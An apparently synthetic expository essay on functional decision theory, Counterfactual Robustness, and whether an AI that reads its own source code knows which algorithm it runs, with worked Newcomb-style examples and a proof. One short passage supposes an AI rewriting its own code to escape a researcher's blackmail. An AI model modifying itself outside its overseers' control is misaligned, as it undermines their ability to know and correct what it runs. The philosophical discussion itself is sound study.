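# When counterfactual robustness is a reasonable assumption for artificial agents that can read their own source code

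## Decision theories and the question of what would happen otherwise

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose among its options, given what it believes and wants. Functional decision theory (FDT) is a recent and disputed addition. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed that an agent should consider the rule by which it chooses, its decision algorithm, rather than only the single act it faces, and ask which output of that algorithm would have the best results. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that works on the safety of advanced AI. The theory grew out of an interest in artificial agents, which may be able to read their own source code.

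In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Alexander Kocurek (2024) argued that asking what would happen if an algorithm's output were different leads to mathematical impossibilities only if we also assume Counterfactual Robustness. This means that the agent would still have been running the same algorithm had the output been different. He thinks human agents rarely satisfy this assumption, but that it may be more reasonable for artificial agents with access to their code.

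### Expected utility

Most decision theorists rank options by expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she has not studied, she values passing at 5 and failing at −2. If she has, these values drop to 1 and −8, because studying is no fun. She is 90% confident that she will pass if she studies and 20% confident that she will pass if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

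Whether a student passes depends on whether she studies. A lazier student who ignores this might argue that studying is wasted effort, since she would have more fun not studying whether she is going to pass or fail. Decision theorists agree that this is her mistake, but they disagree about what "depends" means, and so about how to read "if she studies" in the calculation.

### Conditioning on an act and supposing it

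Yudkowsky and Soares describe a woman who finds a $1 bill and a $100 bill and may pick up only one. If a friend reports that she took the $1, we should conclude that she probably had a good reason. Perhaps a man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. In the ordinary case, she takes the $100. If she had taken the $1 instead, she would have been $99 poorer, because imagining a different choice doesn't add a buyer to the situation.

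Conditioning is the way to respond to the friend's report. One treats the act as news and revises one's beliefs about everything the news bears on, including whatever might have led to the act. The probability of a state s conditional on an act a, written P(s | a), is the probability of s and a together divided by the probability of a. To answer the question about what would have happened, one instead supposes the act changed, lets its consequences change with it, and keeps its background fixed. Kocurek writes the probability of s on the supposition of a with a double bar, P(s ‖ a).

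English marks the difference by the mood of the verb. "If she took the $1, she had a reason" is an indicative conditional, whereas "if she had taken the $1, she would have been poorer" is a counterfactual, a statement of what would be the case if something were so. Despite the name, the if-clause of a counterfactual may be true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) points out. For example, one can argue that Jones took arsenic from the fact that, if he had, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now. This matters for deliberation because an agent weighing its options has to suppose that it takes each one, including the one it will in fact take.

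There are several ways to compute P(s ‖ a). Philosophers often use imaging, which moves the probability of each possible situation in which the agent does not do a to the most similar situation in which the agent does. Statisticians prefer systems of equations. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) recommends that decision theorists use models in which every variable has an equation that fixes its value from its causes. To suppose an act, one deletes the equation for the act, sets the act to the chosen value, and recomputes the variables causally downstream. Everything upstream keeps its old value. The choice between these methods does not affect Kocurek's argument, and for simplicity he takes P(s ‖ a) to be the probability of the counterfactual "if the agent were to do a, s would be the case".

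### Three theories in one notation

A decision situation Δ, as Kocurek defines it, contains the possible states of the world, the agent's probabilities P for those states, the options open to the agent, and a function V that gives the value V(a, s) of taking option a in state s. Evidential decision theory (EDT) scores an option by conditioning on the act:

EDT(Δ, a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · V(a, s)

The sum runs over all the states. An option does well by this formula if it would be good news to learn that one had taken it. Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces the news with a supposition:

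CDT(Δ, a) = Σₛ P(s ‖ a) · V(a, s)

Its defenders hold that a good decision aims at producing good outcomes and not at producing evidence of them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* puts the point. FDT keeps the double bar and changes what stands to the right of it:

FDT(Δ, a) = Σₛ P(s ‖ argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a) · V(a, s)

Here δ is the agent's decision algorithm, which Kocurek represents as a mathematical function that takes a decision situation and an option and returns a value for that option. The algorithm's output in Δ is argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x), the option x to which δ gives the highest value. A follower of CDT supposes "I take option a", whereas a follower of FDT supposes "my decision algorithm outputs option a". All three theories use the same V and have the agent take the option with the highest total.

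EDT, CDT and FDT are all decision algorithms in this sense. When the agent's own δ is FDT, the formula for its choice refers to the formula's own output. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this circularity as harmless because the agent can write down its model of the world using only a name for the output, without knowing what the output will be.

### Newcomb's problem

The three formulas agree in everyday cases such as the exam. The standard case in which they disagree is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice, and her forecasts have been right 99% of the time. Before leaving, she put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she forecast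 one-boxing and nothing if she forecast two-boxing.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent who follows EDT calculates the expected value of each act conditional on performing it, and so takes one box. Given that she takes one box, the box is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she takes both, the box is only 1% likely to be full, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

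An agent who follows CDT reasons that the contents of the opaque box were settled in the past and would be the same whichever act she performed. Let p be her probability that the box is full. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which comes to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of p. This argument has the same form as the lazy student's, but causal theorists consider this one sound because the state of the box does not depend on the act.

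An agent who follows FDT supposes that her algorithm outputs one-boxing. A predictor who is good at working out what the algorithm does would then very probably have forecast one-boxing, so she puts the probability of a full box at 0.99. If she supposes that it outputs two-boxing, she puts the probability at 0.01. Her expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as the evidential theorist's, so she takes one box.

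In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus on who is right. Those who favour one-boxing point out that one-boxers nearly always leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand. Their opponents argue that a friend who could see into the opaque box and wanted the agent to do well would tell her to take both boxes, whether the opaque one held a million or nothing. Schwarz's book compares the one-boxers' riches to those of business-class passengers, who did not get rich by buying the ticket. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards agents only for the choice she expects them to make, however they reason, so an agent who wants the million only has to be someone who predictably takes one box.

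Neal defends two-boxing except when the predictor is near-perfect, an exception that bears on artificial agents. With these sums of money, EDT favours one-boxing once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, and Neal describes how a predictor could do that well using only statistical patterns in ordinary people's choices. In such cases he thinks one should clearly take both boxes. He argues that near-perfect prediction, however, would require the predictor to simulate the chooser's thoughts, and then the chooser could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation. A choice inside the simulation affects what goes into the box, so even CDT favours one-boxing in that case.

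Kocurek is a causal decision theorist, but he accepts FDT's verdict on Newcomb's problem for the sake of argument because he is asking what an agent has to suppose to reach it.

### Subjunctive dependence

The figures of 0.99 and 0.01 in the FDT calculation need to be justified, because the agent supposes a different output and lets the prediction vary with it, even though nothing she does now can change the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this reasoning with a comparison to calculators.

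If two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, perhaps of different designs, are both given 6288 + 1048, someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows the same. A cosmic ray might have disturbed one of the circuits, but if both machines work properly, their displays have to agree. They agree without exchanging any signal, because both compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two such physical systems "subjunctively depend" on the function. FDT rests on this relation, which means that if the function's output were different, the behaviour of both systems would be different.

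On this account, the agreement between two calculators does not depend on a shared engineering tradition. It would hold just as well between a calculator built by humans and one built by aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case, as when a scribe copies the display of a calculator in Paris and would have written something else if the display had been different. Mere correlation does not count, because if the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

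In Newcomb's problem, the agent and the predictor's model of her correspond to the two calculators. The model might be a simulation or a set of notes on scratch paper. As long as it tracks the agent's decision algorithm, the prediction and the act both depend on that algorithm's output. On this view, imagining that the act changes while the prediction stays the same is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 although the sum is still 7336. The same reasoning applies to a prisoner's dilemma, a choice between cooperating with a partner and betraying her, when the partner is the agent's exact psychological twin.

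The relation also explains why FDT differs from EDT. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Schwarz's book gives a smoker these utilities: 1 for smoking without cancer, 0 for neither, −9 for smoking with cancer and −10 for cancer without smoking. If the probability of cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she does not, the evidential formula yields −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so it recommends abstaining. The causal formula favours smoking by 1 whatever the probability of cancer. FDT also recommends smoking, because the gene does not compute anything about her decision, so a different output of her algorithm would not change her genes or her risk of cancer.

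In their formal treatment, Yudkowsky and Soares carry out the supposition by the kind of surgery Sjölander describes, but on a different variable. A follower of CDT sets the variable for her physical act, whereas a follower of FDT sets a variable for the output of her decision function, and the change spreads from there to her act and to the prediction. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) gives the slogan "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." The method needs a diagram of what varies with what. There are well-developed methods for drawing up such a diagram of causal links from observation and experiment. No such methods exist for links that run through a shared function, and Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has the diagram.

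### Supposing that a function has another output

FDT has the agent set the output of a function by hand, which is odd because that output could not have been different. A woman's choice between two bills is contingent, since she could have picked up the other one, but the square of 3 has to be 9. Someone could use the name "squaring" for another operation, or build a machine that is meant to square numbers but displays 10 when given 3, and the square of 3 would still be 9.

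Kocurek's δ is a function in this sense. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem δ assigns 990,000 to one-boxing and 11,000 to two-boxing. Its output is then one-boxing, because 990,000 is the larger number. For its output to be two-boxing, either 11,000 would have to be larger than 990,000 or δ would have to assign different values. Both are impossible. A function that assigned different values to the same inputs would be a different function. Kocurek argues that whether δ has its maximum at a given option is a mathematical fact, and mathematical facts are not contingent, so if the statement that δ has its maximum there is false, it is necessarily false.

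The difficulty arises in every decision. If there are two options and no tie, δ outputs one of them, and the supposition that it outputs the other is impossible. The agent must evaluate both suppositions to choose, and it cannot first discard the impossible one because it is still working out which one that is.

A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose if-clause could not be true. Kocurek's survey article *Counterpossibles* (2021) gives the example "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have ended world hunger." Most people judge this false, but on the standard accounts of counterfactuals it is true, and so is every other counterpossible. These accounts make a counterfactual true if its then-clause holds in all the closest possible situations in which its if-clause holds. A counterpossible's if-clause holds in no possible situation, so there is none in which the then-clause could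 fail. An agent could not use FDT with these accounts. It would be true that the opaque box would be full if δ had the other output, and also true that the box would be empty. The two probabilities in the formula would each be 1 and would add up to 2. FDT needs an account on which some counterpossibles are false, and philosophers have proposed several without agreeing on any.

FDT's proponents saw the problem early. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argued that a theory of idealised decision-making needs "logically impossible counterfactuals". Two years later, Yudkowsky and Soares called the lack of a satisfactory account of them "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT". Soares and Levinstein conceded that FDT needs such an account to succeed, unless somebody finds another way to specify the theory.

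Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They observe that mathematicians reason comfortably about unsettled conjectures, although either the conjecture or its negation is presumably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs to work out only how a certain predictor's forecast would change if the algorithm had a different output, not how to reason about impossibilities in general, and people seem to manage such narrow questions. The comparison with mathematicians is less helpful for an agent that has the algorithm in front of it and could calculate the output than for one that does not yet know what the output will be.

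An artificial agent that can read its own source code may be in that position. It can know exactly which function it computes, which people almost never can. The argument for impossibility held δ fixed while varying the output, but Kocurek denies that an agent always has to do this. The agent's "what if" questions therefore may not have to be about the function it actually computes. This leaves open whether an agent that asks "what if my algorithm chose otherwise?" must suppose an impossibility, and whether reading its own code settles the matter.

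## The Counterfactual Robustness assumption and two readings of "my algorithm"

An agent who wonders what would happen if her algorithm gave a different output may be asking about the function she actually runs, or about whatever function she would then be running. Only the first question has an impossible if-clause. Philosophers of language have long studied the same ambiguity in simpler sentences.

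### Rigid and non-rigid terms

"Hesperus" is an old name for the planet Venus, which is the brightest object in the evening sky apart from the moon. If cosmic dust had dimmed Venus, the brightest object in the evening sky might have been Mars, but Hesperus would still have been Venus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* (2006) takes this example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who coined the term "rigid designator" for an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible situation where that thing exists, and never picks out anything else. "Hesperus" is rigid, but "the brightest object in the evening sky" is not, because it could have picked out Mars.

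Non-rigid terms can also pick out mathematical objects. *The Planets are Nine in Number* (2020) discusses an example that the logician W. V. Quine gave when astronomers counted nine major planets. The number 9 is necessarily greater than 4, but the number of major planets is not, because the solar system could have formed with three. This does not mean that the number 9 could have been 3. Some descriptions are rigid, such as "the successor of 2", which picks out 3 in every possible situation because its referent does not depend on any contingent fact.

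A sentence with a non-rigid description often has two readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Propositional Attitude Reports* gives the example "The shortest spy might not have been a spy." Read de dicto ("about what is said"), the sentence means that there could have been a shortest spy who was not a spy, which is false. Read de re ("about the thing"), it is about the person who is in fact the shortest spy, and it is presumably true because that person might have had another job instead.

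### What "if my algorithm gave output a" can mean

Like "the number of major planets", "my algorithm" describes a mathematical object. The function it picks out depends on contingent facts about the agent, such as her upbringing or her programmer's decisions. Kocurek therefore uses two symbols. The rigid term δ names the function the agent actually uses. The non-rigid term δ̂ ("delta-hat") picks out, in each possible situation, the function the agent uses there.

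Suppose that the agent in Newcomb's problem in fact runs FDT, which outputs one-boxing, but might have run CDT, which outputs two-boxing.

| | Situation in which she runs FDT | Situation in which she runs CDT |
|---|---|---|
| δ picks out | FDT | FDT |
| δ̂ picks out | FDT | CDT |
| "δ outputs two-boxing" | false | false |
| "δ̂ outputs two-boxing" | false | true |

On the de re reading, "if my algorithm output two-boxing" means "if FDT output two-boxing". Since FDT outputs one-boxing, the sentence is a counterpossible, and the same goes for any option that δ does not output. On the de dicto reading, the sentence means "if the algorithm I ran, whichever it was, output two-boxing". This is an ordinary contingent supposition, true in the right-hand column of the table, and the standard accounts of counterfactuals can handle it.

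Kocurek thinks the de dicto reading is arguably enough to give FDT's proponents the verdicts they want. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent's algorithm were one that outputs two-boxing, a predictor who had studied her would very probably have predicted two-boxing and left the box empty. In the smoking problem, having a different algorithm would not have given her different genes.

He adds a third case, Soares and Levinstein's version of Death in Damascus. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. Yesterday he perfectly predicted whether she would stay or flee to Aleppo, and he chose where to look accordingly. She values her life at $1,000, and the journey costs $1. A follower of CDT cannot settle on a plan, because the more confident she is that she will flee, the safer Damascus looks, and the more confident she is that she will stay, the safer Aleppo looks. On the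 de dicto reading of FDT, she reasons that if her algorithm were one that outputs fleeing, Death would have gone to Aleppo. She would die either way, and fleeing would cost her $1, so she stays.

These verdicts depend on when the imagined difference in algorithm begins. If the agent supposes that she acquired another algorithm after the predictor had left, the forecast stays the same and the case for one-boxing disappears. For that case to hold, she has to suppose that she already had the other algorithm when the predictor studied her.

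FDT's proponents nonetheless chose the de re reading. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a functional decision theorist asks, "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?" rather than what would happen if she used a different process to decide. Soares and Levinstein begin with a more neutral formula, in which the agent supposes that "MyAlgorithm" outputs a certain act. They then replace "MyAlgorithm" with a term for FDT itself, because they are mainly interested in agents who follow FDT. For such an agent both terms pick out the same function, but the replacement puts a rigid term where there had been a description, so the supposition can no longer be contingent.

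### Schwarz's question

In December 2018, six years before Kocurek's paper, Schwarz asked why the agent had to suppose something impossible. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and published his objections in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. He suggested that the agent could instead suppose that she is "the kind of agent who chooses A" when faced with this problem. This supposition is contingent, since some possible agents do choose A. Some of those agents may not follow FDT, but Schwarz did not see why that would matter.

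Schwarz noticed that Yudkowsky and Soares further assumed that an FDT agent is certain she follows FDT, and held this certainty fixed under every supposition about what she might do. "I guess there is a reason for this assumption," he wrote, "but they don't tell us." The assumption also appears in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), published by their institute, MIRI, which illustrates FDT with a prisoner's dilemma between two agents "who know they are following FDT".

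Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a variant in which the agent imagines using a different function, and rejected it because they thought it would bring back the impossible suppositions. Their argument does not settle Schwarz's question, because his proposal is about what kind of agent one is and need not mention any particular function.

Another of Schwarz's cases shows that the choice between the two suppositions can change what an agent should do. A woman is deciding whether to have children. She knows that having them would make her miserable, but she would rather be miserable than never have existed. She also has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a happy life is worth 10 to her, a miserable one 4, and never existing 0, and that if FDT recommended against having children, there would be a 90% chance that her father would have had none.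 On the de re reading, not having children is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, and having them is worth 4, so she should have them.

On the de dicto reading, she supposes only that she herself has an algorithm that recommends against children. Her father can still have had the algorithm he actually had, so she would exist, and not having children would be worth 10. A commenter objected that her father could not have faced exactly the same problem, because his existence did not depend on the choice in the same way. Schwarz replied that the case requires only that she has reason to believe he faced the same problem.

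### The principle

Kocurek's answer to Schwarz's question is that the de re version of FDT seems to assume what he calls Counterfactual Robustness:

P(δ̂ = δ ‖ argmaxₓ δ̂(Δ, x) = a) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a) = 1

The statement δ̂ = δ means that the agent is running the function she actually runs. Kocurek treats algorithms as functions, so two programs that return the same values in every decision situation count as one algorithm. The principle has to hold for every option a that the agent is weighing, including those that δ does not output.

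Counterfactual Robustness combines two claims, one for each reading of "my algorithm". The de dicto claim, P(δ̂ = δ ‖ argmaxₓ δ̂(Δ, x) = a) = 1, says that on the supposition that my algorithm, whichever it was, gave output a, I am certain that it would still be δ. The de re claim, P(δ̂ = δ ‖ argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a) = 1, says that on the supposition that δ gave output a, I am certain that I would still be running δ.

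The de dicto half is more surprising. Its supposition is true in some possible situations, such as those in which our one-boxer runs CDT. Under this half of the principle, she disregards all of them and imagines instead that FDT itself outputs two-boxing, which is impossible. This conflicts with the philosopher Daniel Nolan's proposed condition that any possible situation is closer to the actual one than any impossible situation. In the de re half, the supposition is already impossible, and the only issue is whether the agent would still be running the function whose output has changed.

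An agent can accept the de re half and reject the de dicto half. She might think that if FDT recommended two-boxing, she would follow it, but that if she were a two-boxer, it would be because she had become a causal decision theorist. This combination is natural, and many people committed to a theory probably hold something like it about themselves.

The reverse combination is more contrived but consistent. Suppose an engineer tests δ before installing it and installs a backup program if δ fails the test by two-boxing. δ passes. If δ had output two-boxing, the agent would have been running the backup, so the de re half is false. Suppose also that the backup has been checked so thoroughly that the agent could have ended up with a two-boxing program only if the engineer had misread the test of δ. Then, if the agent's program had output two-boxing, it would still have been δ, so the de dicto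 half is true for that option.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an agent for whom a claim much like the de re half fails. In their version of the smoking problem, a lesion determines whether the agent enjoys smoking, and she cannot tell whether she has it. They model her as running one of two decision functions, depending on the lesion. When she supposes that the function for people with the lesion outputs smoking, she gives only probability p to that function controlling what she does. Smoking is worth $1,000 to someone who enjoys it, so the supposition favours smoking by p × $1,000. In Kocurek's notation, an agent's utilities belong to the decision situation, so he would count this as one algorithm with two possible inputs. But the calculation suggests that supposing a different output of a particular function can matter to an agent in proportion to her confidence that she runs it, whereas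 Kocurek claims that it is relevant only if she is certain.

The principle concerns whether the agent would keep her algorithm, but its name can mislead because similar terms have other meanings. Philosophers of computation use them for the requirement that a physical system computes a function only if it would also have given the right outputs for inputs it did not receive. Soares and Levinstein call the link between an agent's choice and Death's location "counterfactually robust", meaning that it would persist if she chose differently.

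### Why the two readings agree if the principle holds

Given the principle, it makes no difference to an option's value whether the agent reads "my algorithm" de re or de dicto. Kocurek lists the further assumptions this result needs. One is that P(· ‖ ·) obeys the usual laws of probability once the supposition is in place, so that the sums in FDT's formula are genuine expected values. Schwarz doubts this for impossible suppositions. The other three do the work in the proof:

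- *Success.* Whatever one supposes is certain on that supposition.
- *Substitution of identicals.* If two terms certainly pick out the same thing on a supposition, exchanging them in a statement does not change its probability on that supposition.
- *Replacement of equivalent antecedents.* If each of two suppositions makes the other certain, every statement has the same probability on both.

In the proof below, let D be the de dicto supposition that δ̂ outputs a, and let R be the de re supposition that δ outputs a.

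1. P(D ‖ D) = 1, by success.
2. P(δ̂ = δ ‖ D) = 1, by the de dicto half of the principle.
3. P(R ‖ D) = 1, by substitution. Putting δ for δ̂ in D turns it into R, so on supposition D the two are equally probable.
4. P(R ‖ R) = 1, by success.
5. P(δ̂ = δ ‖ R) = 1, by the de re half of the principle.
6. P(D ‖ R) = 1, by substitution. Putting δ̂ for δ in R turns it into D.
7. P(s ‖ D) = P(s ‖ R) for every state s, by replacement, since lines 3 and 6 show that D and R make each other certain.
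8. Σₛ P(s ‖ D) · V(a, s) = Σₛ P(s ‖ R) · V(a, s), by multiplying both sides of line 7 by V(a, s) and adding up over the states.

The left side of line 8 is the value of option a on the de dicto reading, and the right side is its value on the de re reading. Since a could be any option, the two versions of FDT rank the options in the same order. Kocurek finds his side assumptions plausible for suppositions about what an algorithm outputs, but he does not claim that they hold for every supposition. For instance, someone who supposes that the substitution rule fails can hardly use it.

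Line 3 shows why the de dicto reading cannot help an agent who satisfies the principle. When δ does not output a, R is impossible. She supposes the contingent claim that her algorithm outputs a, and concludes with certainty that δ outputs a, which is mathematically false. Rewording the question as Schwarz suggests would leave her with the same impossibility. An agent who does not satisfy the principle can make the contingent supposition without being committed to the impossibility.

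In the case of the woman and her father, the two readings disagreed because she could have had a different algorithm while he kept his. If she satisfied the principle, she would be certain that she would still be running FDT, and therefore that FDT recommended against having children. Her father's choice would then matter again, and the value of not having children would fall from 10 to 1 on the de dicto reading too.

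The converse of Kocurek's result does not hold, because the two readings can agree even when Counterfactual Robustness fails. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor with 99% accuracy who has studied the agent would probably forecast two-boxing whether FDT output two-boxing or the agent ran CDT. Two-boxing is worth $11,000 in both cases. So the verdict FDT's proponents want in this problem is no evidence that their agent satisfies Counterfactual Robustness.

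### Being certain which algorithm one runs

An agent may be certain that she runs δ and still violate the principle. Her certainty means that the unconditional probability P(δ̂ = δ) is 1, but the principle concerns which algorithm she would be running if some supposition were true. Similarly, someone can be certain that Venus is the brightest object in the evening sky and still think that if the brightest object had been red, it would have been Mars.

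The two are easy to confuse because certainty survives conditioning. If P(δ̂ = δ) = 1, then P(δ̂ = δ | e) = 1 for any news e that the agent gives a probability above zero. No such rule holds for P(· ‖ ·), because a supposition can lead to situations that the agent is sure are not actual. For example, an agent who is certain that she picked up the $100 bill can suppose that she picked up the $1 bill, and on that supposition she is no longer certain that she picked up the $100 bill.

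Conversely, an agent who satisfies the principle for every option must already be certain which algorithm she runs, at least if supposing works by imaging. Imaging moves probability only out of situations in which the supposition is false. Say an agent gives some probability to running CDT, which outputs two-boxing. When she supposes that her algorithm outputs two-boxing, the supposition is already true in the situations where she runs CDT, so they keep their probability. She is then not certain that she would be running FDT, and the principle fails. Reading her source code might give her that certainty about her algorithm, but she would need a further reason to think she would have had the same code if she had chosen differently.

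### Knowing what the algorithm outputs

An agent can know exactly which function she runs without having worked out its output for the decision she faces, and she can know the output without knowing the function. For example, a man who has always ordered the fish may know that he will order it tonight without knowing how he decides. Counterfactual Robustness requires the agent to keep the function fixed under the supposition, whether or not she knows its output.

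Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent who knows that she follows FDT, is almost certain that FDT outputs one-boxing, and is 99% certain that the opaque box is full. They argue that she still should not take both boxes to collect the extra $1,000, because her confidence does not affect how she evaluates two-boxing. She evaluates it by supposing that FDT outputs two-boxing, and on that supposition the opaque box is probably empty.

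### Keeping the program while the observation changes

The principle also doesn't require an agent to hold fixed what she has seen. The clearest case is the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher. In this version, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees two full boxes.

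EDT and CDT both recommend taking both. The agent knows that the million is there, so she compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000. The agent supposes that her algorithm, given the sight of a full box, outputs one-boxing. There is a 99% chance that the predictor forecast this and filled the box, and a 1% chance that she got it wrong and left the box empty. In that case, the agent would see an empty box and respond to that instead. Let q be the probability that she would then take both boxes and get $1,000. One-boxing is worth

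0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q.

If her algorithm outputs two-boxing at the sight of a full box, there is a 1% chance that the predictor got it wrong and the agent takes $1,001,000. There is a 99% chance that the box is empty. Two-boxing is worth

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q.

An agent who sees an empty box gains nothing by leaving the $1,000, so q should be 1, and the totals are $990,010 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. When she sees a full box, she therefore leaves the $1,000, even though the calculation for two-boxing assigns a 99% chance to situations in which she never sees a full box.

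Yudkowsky and Soares defend this verdict by comparing the problem to one of Derek Parfit's. A driver offers to rescue a hitchhiker from the desert if he will pay her $1,000 in the city, and she can detect a lie 99% of the time. Once he is in the city, paying gains him nothing, but a man who would not pay would probably have died in the desert. They regard the two problems as equivalent and suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are reacting to how the stories are told. They also point out that followers of EDT and CDT would bind themselves in advance to one-boxing if they could.

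Schwarz finds the recommendation "insane". Whether the box is full or empty, someone standing before it gets $1,000 more by taking both. He accepts that FDT agents will more often find the box full, but he does not think this shows what someone should do once she can see what is in it.

Whatever the right verdict is, the calculation changes the observation and keeps the program the same. Yudkowsky and Soares formally define FDT as a function of the agent's model of the world and her observations. Seeing a full box determines which of the function's outputs she supposes to be different. Under that supposition, she might see an empty box instead, and she would then be running the same function on a different input.

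They also describe her as thinking that, if "this procedure" outputs two-boxing, her brain probably does not implement it. The procedure here is only her response to a full box, so her thought does not deny Counterfactual Robustness, though it sounds as if it does. Kocurek's δ is a function that covers every decision situation, including the one with the empty box, and she can keep the same δ while using a different part of it.

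For an artificial agent, reading its source code is also an observation. If the agent lets its observation of a full box change under the supposition, it needs a reason to hold fixed the program it read.

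## What an agent knows when it has read its own source code

An artificial agent that reads its own source code sees text. Counterfactual Robustness is about a mathematical function, and the agent needs more than the text to be certain which function it runs. For example, a household robot might find a decision-making program on its disk and still be unsure whether that program controls its arms, which function the program computes, and what the program will output in the robot's current situation.

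| What the agent knows | An agent without this knowledge | Does the de re reading need it? |
|---|---|---|
| The text of its program | A person | No, if the agent can identify its function in some other way |
| That this program is the one running | A robot whose engineer may have changed the program since saving the file | Yes |
| Which function the program computes | A robot that cannot read the language of the file | Yes |
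| The function's output in the present situation | An agent that has not finished deliberating | No |

### From the text to the function

The source code an agent has read may be out of date. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a researcher who obtains an AI's original source code in order to blackmail it. The AI then has a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher acts. If it does, the researcher's copy no longer describes the running program, and an AI that had kept only that copy would be just as misinformed about itself.

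An agent can also be certain that a program is running somewhere without being certain that the program is running here. *Identity and quining in UDT* (updateless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT) discusses agents that find themselves in the world by looking for whatever runs their source code. Its author objects that someone who installs an AI in a robot knows where the AI is, and has no reason to let it mistake itself for something else with the same code. FDT's supposition covers every copy at once, but the agent still has to know which body will carry out its choice.

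A program's text defines a function once the rules of the programming language are fixed. The description "the function that this text computes under these rules" is rigid, like "the successor of 2", because what a text computes under given rules is a mathematical fact. An agent that is certain it runs this text can therefore name that function δ and be certain that it runs δ.

An agent that has read its own source code may still fail to recognise its algorithm, δ, when it is written differently. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no general method can tell from two program texts whether they compute the same function. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could recognise its own algorithm in an opponent whose program is written in a foreign programming language or deliberately obscured. Kocurek counts two such programs as the same algorithm, so an agent might be certain that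 it runs δ and still not recognise a second copy of δ when it meets one.

An agent can also know which function it computes without knowing what that function outputs. Someone who reads a short program that prints the trillionth prime number knows which number the program defines, but would have to run it, or do equivalent work, to learn the digits.

On the de re reading, the agent doesn't need to know what the function δ outputs, because she supposes each possible output in turn. She does need to know that she runs δ, because FDT's formula multiplies the probability of a state, on the supposition that δ outputs a, by V(a, s), the value of her taking option a in that state. If she doesn't run δ, it could output a while she does something else.

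Suppose a predictor has studied someone else's program, δ, and has filled the opaque box if the prediction was that δ would take one box. An agent running an unrelated program then chooses. If she puts δ into FDT's formula, the expected payoffs are the familiar $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so mistaking δ for her own algorithm would lead her to take one box. She would forgo $1,000 by doing so, whatever δ outputs, because the predictor never considered her program.

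### How a program can contain its own description

It may seem impossible for a program to contain its own text. The text would have to include a complete copy of itself, which would include another copy, and so on without end. Programmers avoid this with a trick that the writer Douglas Hofstadter named "quining", after the logician W. V. Quine. It also works in English:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

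Anyone who follows this instruction writes out all of it, including the part in quotation marks. The text quotes only half of itself, and the instruction for using the quotation produces the rest, so there is no endless series of copies.

In 1938, the mathematician Stephen Kleene proved a general version known as his second recursion theorem. For any computable procedure f that takes the text of a program and an input x, there is a program e that returns f(e, x) when given x. In other words, e computes f using its own text as the first input.

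The proof uses the same trick. For a program y that takes two inputs, let y[y] be the program we get by fixing y's first input to the text of y. Let d be a program that takes y and x and returns f(y[y], x), and let e be d[d]. Given x, e returns what d returns on inputs d and x, which is f(d[d], x), or f(e, x).

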